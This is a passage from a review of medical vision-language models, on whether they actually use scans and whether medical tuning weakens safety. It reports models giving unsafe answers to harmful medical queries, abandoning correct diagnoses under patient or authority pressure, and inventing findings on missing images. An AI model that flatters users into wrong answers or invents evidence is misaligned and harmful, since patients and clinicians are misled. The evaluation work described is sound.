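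LLaVA-Med's pneumonia answers depended entirely on the wording of the prompt. It called every film clear with either order of the two options, and every film abnormal with the other four wordings. Its accuracy was exactly 50% with all six, so an average would not show that its answers had changed. Wording also explains much of its poor result on brain tumours, because it got 77% right when "No tumour" came before "Tumour". LLaVA reached 85% with the same wording, so a better prompt would not have closed the gap between the two models.

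MedGemma's results also depended on the instruction to answer in one word. When McLaughlin and colleagues asked it "Does this image contain pneumonia?" without that instruction, it refused to answer for all 100 films. With the instruction, it refused for one film and got 72 right. Averaged over all tasks and wordings, removing the instruction cut MedGemma's correct answers from 68% to 36%, while Gemma's stayed at 45%. A study that allowed only free answers would have found that Gemma beat MedGemma on three of the four tasks.

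These results don't show that tuning makes a model more sensitive to wording in general. With one-word answers, MedGemma's share of correct pneumonia answers ranged from 56% to 76% across the six wordings, while Gemma's ranged from 15% to 56%, mostly because of refusals. With free answers, MedGemma was less steady than Gemma.

A model that gives consistent answers may not be using the scan. *PSF-Med* (2026) measures how often rewording a question changes a medical model's answer, and it found few changes for MedGemma 27B. But 84% to 89% of that model's answers stayed the same without the image, so its consistency may come partly from relying on the text.

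### Asking for a description instead

A yes-or-no question might miss knowledge that a model would show in a longer answer. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore asked each model to describe the image in detail for a physician. They then used GPT-5.1 to classify the disease as present or absent from the description alone.

This barely helped with brain tumours, raising MedGemma's F1 from 83 to 84. For pneumonia, MedGemma's score rose from 59 to 64 and Gemma's from 54 to 65. For skin cancer, Gemma's score rose from 42 to 65. Results for breast cancer stayed near chance.

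Much of Gemma's gain probably came from removing refusals, since GPT-5.1 always gave an answer. Scores of 64 and 65 are still below the 67 that always answering "yes" would get. The descriptions may contain some information that direct questions do not elicit, but there is little sign that the yes-or-no format hides strong diagnostic skill.

Part of the problem may lie in the image encoder. McLaughlin and colleagues measured how well each encoder's output separated healthy from diseased images, on a scale where 0 means the two groups overlap and 1 means they are far apart. The average score was 0.10 for brain scans and 0.026 for chest X-rays. LLaVA-Med's encoder did not consistently separate the two groups better than LLaVA's.

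All four models in the study have between 4 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. With 100 images per task, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The pairs also don't fully isolate the effect of medical tuning. MedGemma and the chat version of Gemma had separate instruction training, and McLaughlin and colleagues compared LLaVA-Med 1.5 with LLaVA 1.6, though LLaVA-Med 1.5 may not have been built from that version.

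In Google's own tests, reported in the *MedGemma Technical Report*, MedGemma 4B outperformed Gemma 3 4B on image questions, which is consistent with the more favourable half of these results. Nobody appears to have repeated the four tasks with MedGemma 1.5 or MedGemma 2.

### One starting model, two medical versions

In a larger comparison from November 2026, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa tested a newer starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and two medical models that different teams had built from it, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays. Each finding was present in 432 films and absent from another 432, with equal numbers of men and women and of three age groups.

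The table shows what share of the films with each finding the models identified, followed by their accuracy on all the questions.

| Finding | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Fluid around the lung | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| Mass | 3% | 62% | 1% |
| Nodule | 1% | 54% | 0% |
| Partial collapse | 2% | 63% | 48% |
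| Enlarged heart | 29% | 51% | 12% |
| Hazy patches (infiltration) | 40% | 59% | 64% |
| **Accuracy, all questions** | **52%** | **62%** | **53%** |

Medical tuning worked well for Lingshu, but HuatuoGPT-Vision gained almost nothing from it. Both Qwen and HuatuoGPT-Vision missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax, which can kill within hours, though their answers were fluent. HuatuoGPT-Vision described the lungs as "well-expanded" in images that showed a collapsed lung.

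Lingshu was better than Qwen at telling films with a pneumothorax from films without one. Kale and Bajwa used the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" to rank the films by how likely a pneumothorax was. Given one film with the condition and one without, Lingshu ranked the affected film higher 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Qwen. Lingshu also answered "yes" to 49% of the questions and Qwen to only 9%, so it may have been readier to report disease, but that alone would not explain its better ranking.

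Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on films where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Lingshu found 86% of them but also gave false alarms on a quarter of the healthy films. Qwen and HuatuoGPT-Vision again found none, even among the 144 largest. Yet a simple classifier using the two models' internal activity detected the condition better than chance. Some of the information had reached the language model but did not affect its answer, so weak encoders do not fully explain these failures.

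Size made little difference to this failure. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL found only 19 of the original 432 cases. MedGemma improved from 38% at 4 billion parameters to 57% at 27 billion, but Kale and Bajwa did not test the matching Gemma models, so those figures don't measure what tuning added.

### Swapping the image

In a swapped-image test, researchers keep the question and replace the image with one from another patient. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran such a test as members of Cohere Labs' open research community. They used three main measures:

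- **Visual Reliance Score** is accuracy with the real images minus accuracy with the swapped ones.
- **Image Sensitivity** is the share of answers that change after the swap, whether or not they were right.
- **Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate** is the share of all responses that describe something in the image but give the same final answer after the swap.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right with the real images and 62 right with swapped ones. Its Visual Reliance Score is 8 points, meaning that 8 points of its accuracy depend on having the correct image. The same score can result if the swap turns 8 right answers wrong and changes nothing else, for an Image Sensitivity of 8%, or if it turns 20 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, for an Image Sensitivity of at least 32%. If 60 of the 100 responses describe a visual finding, and 40 of those keep the same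 answer after the swap, the Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate is 40%.

If half the films in a yes-or-no test show disease, a random replacement has the same correct answer as the original about half the time. A perfect reader would therefore change only about 50% of its answers and have a Visual Reliance Score of about 50 points, so models' scores on such a test should be compared with 50, not 100. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model invented its description, since the new film may show the same thing.

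Zafar and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two medically tuned versions that other researchers had trained using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. One version was trained on text questions and the other on questions with images. Zafar and colleagues tested the models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

| | Starting model | Tuned on text | Tuned on images and text |
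|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual Reliance Score | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Image Sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning raises accuracy but weakens the use of the image. The fall in Image Sensitivity is the strongest evidence because it is about 34 of 400 answers. The gain in accuracy is only nine answers, and the differences in Visual Reliance Score are also small for a test of this size.

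The gains differed by benchmark. The image-tuned model had trained on questions from PMC-VQA, a set built from images in medical articles. Its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 50% to 57% with the real images, but from 29% to 48% with a blank grey one, so it had evidently learned a lot about how the questions relate to their answers. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the gain depended on the images. Accuracy rose from 54% to 63% with the real images and stayed at 44% with blank ones.

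Image Sensitivity on VQA-RAD nevertheless fell from 43% to 29%, while the Visual Reliance Score rose from 9 to 17 points. Zafar and colleagues see the fall as a loss of grounding and attribute the higher reliance score to better text shortcuts. But a model that answered from the text alone would give the same answer to both images, so its reliance score would be zero. Neither measure is safe to use alone, because the tuned model may instead have made fewer pointless changes to its answers, so that a larger share of the remaining changes followed the image.

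The most widely quoted figures, 38% to 43%, are shares of all responses, by the paper's definition. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary for general readers, instead describes them as the share of visual claims that had no effect on the answer. Among responses that made a visual claim, between 53% and 61% kept the same answer after the swap.

In one worrying example, Zafar and colleagues asked whether a patient's liver was normal but replaced the abdominal CT with a chest X-ray. The image-tuned model answered that the X-ray could not establish this. The text-tuned model's answer also acknowledged that a chest X-ray gives a poor view of the liver, but then described the liver as normal in size and shape.

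### High scores without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can do well on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the images. They trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On test questions it had not trained on, the model outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

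This text-only model was also medically tuned, but its training taught it nothing about how to read an X-ray. Tuning a multimodal model on a benchmark's training questions may therefore produce a large gain that has little to do with the scans. This could be the case whenever a tuned model improves on its base model mainly on benchmarks from its own training data. It is a smaller concern for results such as Lingshu's on pneumothorax, where every film came with the same question and half the answers were "no".

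Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks, three of them medical. Four general models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

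To build fairer tests, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models could answer without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 68.8% to 23.2%. But the questions have five options, so three models guessing independently would eliminate about half of them by chance. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned sets only to compare the models involved, and they don't claim that models never use images.

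Models can also describe an image that nobody sent. Asadi and colleagues asked several leading models 200 questions about missing images, and on average the models gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it tended to make up serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. If a scan failed to upload in a hospital, a doctor could still receive an alarming report on it.

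*Mirage Probes* (2026) suggests that such answers have two causes. Sometimes a model's internal activity resembles what an image would produce, and sometimes the model follows patterns in the text. Cleaning up the text of benchmarks and training data may reduce answers that come from text patterns, but probably won't stop those that come from image-like internal activity.

### Microsoft's stress tests

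Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six models in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). Nearly all were general models without medical tuning, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of tuning, but they show that general models can neglect the image too.

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on a benchmark of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on one of cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be solved from the text alone.

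Gu and colleagues then picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many asked for the diagnosis and gave five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response when the necessary image is missing.

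Further tests traced part of GPT-5's text-only score to the answer options. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, it fell to 20.0%, which is chance level. The model had apparently learned which diagnosis tends to be correct among a familiar set of alternatives. With the image present, the same replacement raised the score to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

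In another test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign of brittle links between images and answers, though they accept that some of the new images may have been harder. GPT-5 still chose the option that matched the new image about half the time, which a model working from the text alone could not have done.

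### Clinical context or guesswork?

Defenders of these models can reply that doctors don't read scans in isolation either. Gu and colleagues complain that a model might diagnose pneumonia because the patient has a productive cough and a fever, which often go with it, but a good doctor also uses that association.

The sixty-year-old man with pneumonia shows how context and image should combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of patients with his fever and cough have pneumonia, and that a white patch like his is eight times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. His odds before the X-ray are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The patch multiplies them by eight, to 3.4, which is a probability of 77%. If he had no symptoms and only a 5% chance of pneumonia beforehand, the same patch would raise that chance to only 30%. With his fever and cough, a clear X-ray that cut the odds to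 a fifth would lower his chance from 30% to 8%.

Context therefore should change the answer, and so should the image. A model that used only the history would stay at 30% whatever the film showed. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Sound use of context | Guessing from the text |
|---|---|---|
| A film with the opposite finding | The answer usually changes, unless the history is very strong | The answer stays the same |
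| Another patient's film with the same finding | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Fever and cough removed from the notes | Confidence falls, most of all when the film is unclear | The answer may change completely |
| Options reordered or question reworded | The answer stays the same | The answer often changes |
| No film | The model says so, and gives at most a provisional estimate | The model answers as before, and may describe a film |

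*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) combines the first two rows into one score, using only questions that the model first answered correctly. The score is the share of answers that change when the film is replaced by one with the opposite finding, minus the share that change when the replacement has the same finding. If 70% change in the first case and 15% in the second, the score is 55 points. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or changes its answers at random. This avoids the main weakness of Image Sensitivity, which counts random changes as use of the image.

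Kale and Bajwa used a similar score for their chest X-rays. They subtracted the changes caused by slight rotation, brightness adjustment and compression from those caused by an X-ray with the opposite finding. Qwen scored 7.5 points, HuatuoGPT-Vision 9.1 and Lingshu 45.7. Their questions contained no patient history, so good use of context can't explain Qwen's low score.

By these standards, the reply about context explains some of the evidence. GPT-5's small loss on the *JAMA* cases may well reflect sound reasoning from detailed histories. The reply doesn't explain the results on the 175 NEJM questions, which clinicians chose because the text gave no clue to the answer. It is even less convincing for ReXVQA. If a model without images can beat radiologists, the text must contain clues from how people built the test, since clinical clues would have helped the radiologists too.

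A more demanding test erases the lesion and leaves the rest of the patient's image in place. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) applied this test to current models. Gemini 4 Argon still reported the erased lesion in 41% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 52% and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. On images that had never contained a lesion, they reported one in only 9%, 23% and 28% of cases, respectively. Something else in the altered images, perhaps a secondary sign of disease or a trace of the editing, seems to have prompted the false reports.

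The same study reports a much better result from training Qwen3.5-4B on altered versions of medical images to produce MedScope-4B. The rate at which the model reported erased lesions fell from 42.0% to 9.6%, while its accuracy on images with real lesions rose from 75.8% to 84.9%. Its false reports on untouched, lesion-free images also fell, from 19.4% to 7.6%. The model may have learned to recognise the editing, but that would not explain the improvement on untouched images. Lingshu-7B reported erased lesions in 32.0% of cases, less often than the leading general models, but it was right on only 52.7% of images with real lesions. MedScope's training made the image necessary for a correct answer, whereas much ordinary medical tuning rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it.

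## Does medical tuning weaken safety?

A model that reads a scan correctly can still do harm by helping someone who wants to hurt a patient, or by dropping a correct finding because the patient disputes it. Researchers need different tests for these two failures, because a model could refuse every request for a poison and still abandon a correct diagnosis when an anxious patient objects.

The best evidence on both comes from four studies that used only text. Their results apply to medical multimodal models only if tuning on images and text changes behaviour in much the same way as tuning on text alone.

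### Answering dangerous questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a test of 1,100 high-risk medical queries, with 110 in each of ten categories such as deliberate overdose, covert poisoning and harm to a fetus. Language models drafted the queries, and reviewers with medical backgrounds removed the implausible ones and rewrote the rest to sound medically realistic. A safe answer withholds the dangerous detail and, ideally, points the person towards proper care.

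A GPT-5 model judged the answers. The main measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of queries that draw any unsafe medical content, even if partial or hedged. A stricter measure counts only answers with concrete instructions someone could follow. On 200 queries that people also labelled, the model's safe or unsafe labels matched theirs 91% of the time.

Li and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with safety training, as the backbone of three further models in the test:

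| Model | Further training | Unsafe response rate | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | General conversation | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to about 673 of the 1,100 queries, compared with about 18 for the Instruct model. Both models did worst on queries about illegal organ removal, where 92.7% of UltraMedical's answers were unsafe.

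The other medical version's rate rose by only 3.2 points. The version tuned on general conversation rose by 2.9, so any further training may weaken safety slightly, whether or not the data are medical. Li and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how developers train the model, not just on whether they use medical data.

UltraMedical's medical gains were modest by comparison. Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, the developers' model page, reports a score of 76.8 on a group of medical benchmarks, against 71.4 for the Instruct model. The training included more than 100,000 preference examples, and the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers to a reference model's, roughly doubled. Preference training evidently doesn't guarantee safety, since a model can learn to write answers that judges like without learning when not to answer.

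Li and colleagues also argue that medical tuning makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on, but their totals don't support this very well. About 78% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers contained usable instructions, compared with 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model. UltraMedical gave a far larger number of dangerous instructions because it gave far more unsafe answers, and its typical unsafe answer was no more detailed.

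The low rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needs some care, because a model that refused everything would score zero. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by scoring whether answers offer safe and informative guidance, on which the Instruct model scored 96.2%. But they used their 1,000 harmless medical questions only to test separate safety filters, so it is unclear how often the Instruct model would refuse a legitimate question from a toxicologist.

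### Safer than what?

Li and colleagues single out one medical model, Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, as the exception whose tuning made it safer. Its unsafe response rate was 23.9%, down from 59.7% for its backbone. But that backbone was the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which had not yet had the instruction and safety training that produced the Instruct model. They had measured UltraMedical against the Instruct model. If the same yardstick applies to every medical version, the exception disappears:

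| Medical model | Unsafe response rate | Change from pretrained Llama (59.7%) | Change from Instruct Llama (1.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | −54.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Aloe-Beta | 23.9% | −35.8 points | +22.3 points |
| UltraMedical | 61.2% | +1.5 points | +59.6 points |

The right comparison depends on the question. To find out what a training run did, researchers need to compare the medical model with its own starting model (a tuned pair). Aloe-Beta started from the pretrained model, so its training reduced unsafe answers. Li and colleagues credit the safety examples that its developers mixed in with the clinical data.

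On MedHarm's queries, Aloe-Beta is about fifteen times as likely as the Instruct model to give an unsafe answer. A hospital can download either model, so this difference matters to its choice regardless of which model Aloe-Beta was trained from.

The Aloe model built from Qwen2.5-7B had an unsafe response rate of 22.6%, close to that of the Llama version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general model that a hospital might use instead, had a rate of 20.7%. Aloe was therefore much less safe than Llama's Instruct model but only slightly less safe than Qwen's, mostly because Qwen's Instruct model was itself much less safe than Llama's.

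UltraMedical's starting model is less certain than the jump from 1.6% to 61.2% implies. Li and colleagues list it as the Instruct model, as does Tsinghua C3I Lab's metadata, but the text on the lab's page says UltraMedical builds on Llama-3.1-8B, without the word "Instruct". *UltraMedical* (2024), the paper on the earlier versions, describes tuning Llama 3 base models, which had only been pretrained.

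If the Llama 3.1 version began the same way, medical tuning didn't destroy any safety training, because the developers had never included it. The other figures fit that explanation as well as they fit the usual one. Two more medical models that Li and colleagues trace to Llama 3 8B, OpenBioLLM and JSL-Med, had rates of 61.8% and 62.7%. Those rates and the ones for UltraMedical and the pretrained Llama 3.1 are all within three points of one another, so roughly 60% may just be the typical rate for a Llama of this size with little safety training. Whether UltraMedical lost its safety training or never had any matters for explaining what tuning does, but it makes no difference to someone who installs the model.

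### Requests that continue over several turns

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *JMedEthicBench*. They tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn Japanese conversations in which a user presses for something that breaches the Japan Medical Association's guidelines. Each reply's score was the average of two language models' ratings, from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). On a sample of 327 replies, these averages had a rank correlation of 0.80 with human annotators' scores.

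One of the medical models was II-Medical, which its developers tuned from Qwen3 in two sizes.

| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

The tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored lower on safety than the untuned 8-billion-parameter model. Medical tuning thus lowered the score by more than a fourfold increase in size had raised it. Each score averages about 7,000 replies, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But both medical models come from one developer, so the result is stronger evidence about II-Medical's training than about medical tuning in general.

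Liu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of conversations in which all three replies scored above 2 on the ten-point scale. They treat a score of 1 or 2 as a complete failure to refuse. The smaller II-Medical model passed 14.7% of the Japanese conversations and the larger passed 16.9%. In English, both passed about 8%. All six medical models that they tested in both languages did worse in English, so poor Japanese can't explain their low scores. The language test confirms that the medical models are unsafe in English, but it did not include Qwen3, so it doesn't show that tuning made them unsafe.

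The conversations became harder as they went on, and the median score across all 22 models fell from about 9.5 for the first reply to 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. MedHarm uses single questions with no follow-up, so its rates probably understate what a persistent user could get.

### Orders to a hospital robot

The largest set of paired comparisons had a different result. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received a written description of the room, including three patients, a nurse, a visitor and the equipment, along with an instruction and a list of 11 actions the robot could take, such as moving to a place, picking something up or switching a machine on or off. The model had to return a command in a fixed computer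 format or refuse. Nakao and Takemoto assessed only these responses, and no robot carried out the commands.

The evaluation used 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, including delaying an emergency response, breaching a patient's privacy and stealing supplies. GPT-5.4 compared each response with the AMA's principles. The violation rate, which is the share of responses that broke at least one principle, averaged 54.4% across all 72 models.

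Nakao and Takemoto paired each of the 14 medical models with a general-purpose counterpart. Seven of the medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 points lower (p = 0.451), which means that if tuning made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time.

Nakao and Takemoto conclude that medical tuning brings no significant overall safety benefit, and their figures give no sign of overall harm either. But a test on 14 pairs could easily miss a moderate effect, and several of the pairs share a developer and a training method, so there are fewer than 14 independent results. The average also hides movement in both directions:

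| Medical models | Violation rate compared with the general counterpart |
|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Lower |
| MedGemma 27B | Lower |
| MedGemma 4B | Higher |
| Aloe | Higher |
| OpenBioLLM | Higher |
| Meditron3 | Higher |

UltraMedical, which did so badly in MedHarm, looks like a success here, and Aloe, which Li and colleagues praised, looks like a failure.

The disagreement over Aloe probably comes from the choice of baseline. Li and colleagues compared Aloe with a pretrained model, while Nakao and Takemoto compared it with what they call general-purpose counterparts. Nakao and Takemoto do not name each counterpart, but a pretrained model would be poorly suited to their task, which requires following instructions and writing valid commands. If the counterparts were Instruct models, the two studies agree, because Aloe was also less safe than the Instruct model in MedHarm.

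In MedHarm, UltraMedical did no better than the pretrained Llama and far worse than the Instruct one, so the choice of comparison model doesn't explain the result, and the explanation has to lie in the task. The Llama family produced the safest open model in MedHarm's main results, but it was the least safe family in the robot-control study, where its 17 models had an average violation rate of 80.7% and every one exceeded 60%.

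Nakao and Takemoto suggest that safety training carries over poorly from ordinary conversation to structured commands. The content of the instructions may also matter. Models were better at refusing instructions to steal or destroy than instructions to adjust a device or delay a response, which can look routine.

A model's starting rate of unsafe responses limits how much tuning can appear to help or harm. A model that starts at 1.6% can improve by at most 1.6 percentage points but worsen by about 98, while one that starts at 80.7% can improve by more than 80 points but worsen by only about 19. If medical tuning only changed a model's behaviour at random, it would nearly always look harmful in MedHarm and quite often look beneficial in the robot study.

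UltraMedical's better result may also have little to do with ethics. If tuning made the model worse at writing valid commands, or at following instructions of any kind, it would carry out fewer harmful instructions. Nakao and Takemoto checked for models that refuse everything by rewriting all 270 instructions as harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, and this refusal rate had no overall link with the violation rate. However, they don't report UltraMedical's rate, and they counted only explicit refusals, so the test would miss clumsy or incomplete plans.

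Medical multimodal models mostly answer questions in words, so MedHarm and JMedEthicBench are closer to their work than the robot study is. On such tasks, both studies found that some medical models are much less safe than the general models a hospital could use instead. The II-Medical results are the strongest evidence that tuning itself was responsible, but the robot study is a good reason not to assume the same of every medical model or task.

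### Giving way to a patient

A model can also fail when nobody means any harm. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven text models the same clinical cases in two forms, one tidy and one closer to the way patients talk. They call the test AI-MASLD, after a liver disease, because a liver can look normal in routine blood tests and still fail under load.

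The cases come in six sets of 40, and each set adds one complication, such as irrelevant detail, strong emotion or events told out of order. In one set, the patient's account contradicts the objective findings. For example, a patient firmly denies drinking, but the liver tests point to alcohol. Senior clinicians wrote the cases and the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with those of two clinicians who checked a sample.

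The seven models included Qwen3-8B and a version of it tuned on medical text. Exam questions from MedQA made up 40% of the tuning data, structured medical dialogue another 40%, and conversations between doctors and patients the remaining 20%. Shen and colleagues took the cases each model had judged correctly in tidy form and counted how many it got wrong once the patient contradicted the evidence.

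| Contradiction cases (of 40) | Qwen3-8B | Medically tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in tidy form | 33 | 28 |
| Of those, reversed under contradiction | 9 (27%) | 14 (50%) |
| Wrong in tidy form, then correct | 2 | 6 |
| Correct under contradiction | 26 | 20 |

The tuned model reversed half of its correct judgements. The same failure would affect the sixty-year-old man with pneumonia if a model withdrew its finding after he mentioned the clinic's conclusion.

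The reversal rate, however, leaves out cases where a model corrected a mistake when the patient's contradiction appeared. The tuned model did this six times, so its net loss was eight correct answers, compared with seven for Qwen3-8B. The tuned model was less accurate from the start and much less steady, but there is little evidence that patients can mislead it more easily on balance.

Chance could also explain the difference in reversals. Shen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00049 beside the tuned model's reversals and say that this rules chance out, but their supplementary table shows that this p-value compares the tuned model with DeepSeek, a much larger general model. Fisher's exact test on 9 reversals in 33 cases against 14 in 28 gives a p-value of about 0.11.

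In a second set of cases, the models had to judge which of a patient's problems was most urgent. When the patient described the problems in everyday language, Qwen3-8B reversed 8 of its 38 correct judgements (21%) and the tuned model reversed 10 of 34 (29%). The tuned model again reversed a larger share, but the difference was even smaller.

To test equal treatment, Shen and colleagues changed the patient's sex, age or place of residence and checked whether a model still identified the same clinical facts. Their consistency score, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.850 for Qwen3-8B to 0.675 for the tuned version. The tuned version treated the two patients differently in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 for Qwen3-8B, and Fisher's exact test again gives a p-value of about 0.11.

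The published example of such a pair has a further problem, because the patients differ in both demographics and how they describe their symptoms. The first is a 45-year-old male engineer whose crushing chest sensation is described in clinical language. The second is a 68-year-old female cleaner who talks mainly about her itchy feet and mentions a tight chest in passing. A model that missed her tight chest might be biased, or it might have trouble with rambling speech. Both faults are dangerous for patients, but developers would need to fix them differently.

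Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden most of this. In tidy cases without distracting detail, each of the seven models picked out between 92.5% and 95% of the clinical facts on average. A hospital relying on that figure would have seen no reason to prefer Qwen3-8B to the tuned version. The tidy cases did give some warning, although Shen and colleagues say they gave none. The tuned model got 28 of the tidy contradiction cases right, compared with 33 for Qwen3-8B, and 34 of the tidy urgency cases, compared with 38.

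The comparison uses only one tuned model and one mix of data, so it can show that medical tuning may come with less stable judgement, but not how often it does. General-purpose models can also have this weakness. GPT-5 reversed 9 of 33 correct judgements, the same number as Qwen3-8B, while DeepSeek reversed 2 of 34.

Another limit of the contradiction cases is that they reward a model for favouring the objective findings, so a model that always rejected the patient's account would do very well. A fuller test would include cases in which the patient is right and the record is wrong, for example because a laboratory mixed up two samples.

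### Pressure on models that read images

Several studies have put medical multimodal models under similar pressure, with some alarming results. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) asked four models 400 yes-or-no questions about real scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns, and in half of the conversations the user also attached a fake prescription. MedGemma 4B abandoned 99.6% of its correct answers, compared with 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

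MedGemma abandoned correct answers even though it had trained on the dataset that the questions came from. But Ahmed and colleagues did not test its base model, Gemma 3, so we cannot tell how much of the problem came from medical tuning. If Gemma 3 also abandoned 97% of its correct answers, tuning would have changed almost nothing. General models often abandoned correct answers too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 88% of them when the user attached the prescription.

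A doctor cannot reliably predict a model's later answers from what it first writes about the evidence. In 385 conversations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B dismissed the prescription as evidence and initially kept its correct answer, but in 77% of them it later switched to the wrong one.

In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) tested three general and three medical models of similar size. They told each model that a senior radiologist, a panel of radiologists or a current guideline contradicted its answer. On a set of radiology questions, the best and worst performers were both general models. IDEFICS2 kept 30% of its correct answers under all three kinds of pressure, and Qwen3-VL kept none.

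The same Qwen3-VL-8B kept nearly half of its answers in Ahmed's study. Aranya and Desai used a harder test, because an answer had to survive all three challenges and each came with expert authority. As with harmful requests, the choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. Across their six models, those that made things up least tended to give in most. The six include LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Med, which are nearly a matched pair of untuned and medically tuned models, but the study did not analyse what tuning changed.

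A model that can't do the task will fail a test of sycophancy even if it has no tendency to please users, so some apparent sycophancy may be incompetence. *EchoBench* (2025) reports that LLaVA-Med 1.5 went along with misleading suggestions more than 95% of the time, but attributes its poor results mainly to a failure to follow the task's instructions, which led to irrelevant and wrong answers. MedDr, another medical model, had a rate of 58%.

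The image evidence on harmful requests is even more indirect. In McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, MedGemma readily gave one-word diagnoses where Gemma often refused. Those questions were legitimate, so this counted in MedGemma's favour, but it is not known whether MedGemma would also readily answer questions that a model should refuse. In the robot study, MedGemma 4B violated medical ethics more often than its general counterpart. But that test included no picture, and the two models also differ in their instruction training, so the result can't be attributed to the medical data alone.

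## Why medical tuning can change behaviour it was not meant to change

In MedHarm, one medical version of Llama gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of the queries and another to 61.2%. A good explanation of how tuning affects safety has to account for both results. Researchers have proposed four reasons why tuning can make a model less safe. The tuning may do nothing to protect what the model learned earlier, the model's original safety training may have been shallow, the new data may teach it to always answer, or some of that data may be wrong. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models, and much of it from tuning on data that isn't medical.

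### Nothing in the loss protects a refusal

Developers usually tune a model by minimising

*L* = −Σᵢ ln *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is a training question, with its image if it has one, *a*ᵢ is the answer the developers want, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Every term in the sum concerns a medical answer. If the data contain no harmful requests, the model can stop refusing them without raising the loss. This is catastrophic forgetting, the effect that MedMO's developers blamed for the fall in its exam scores after the first stage of training.

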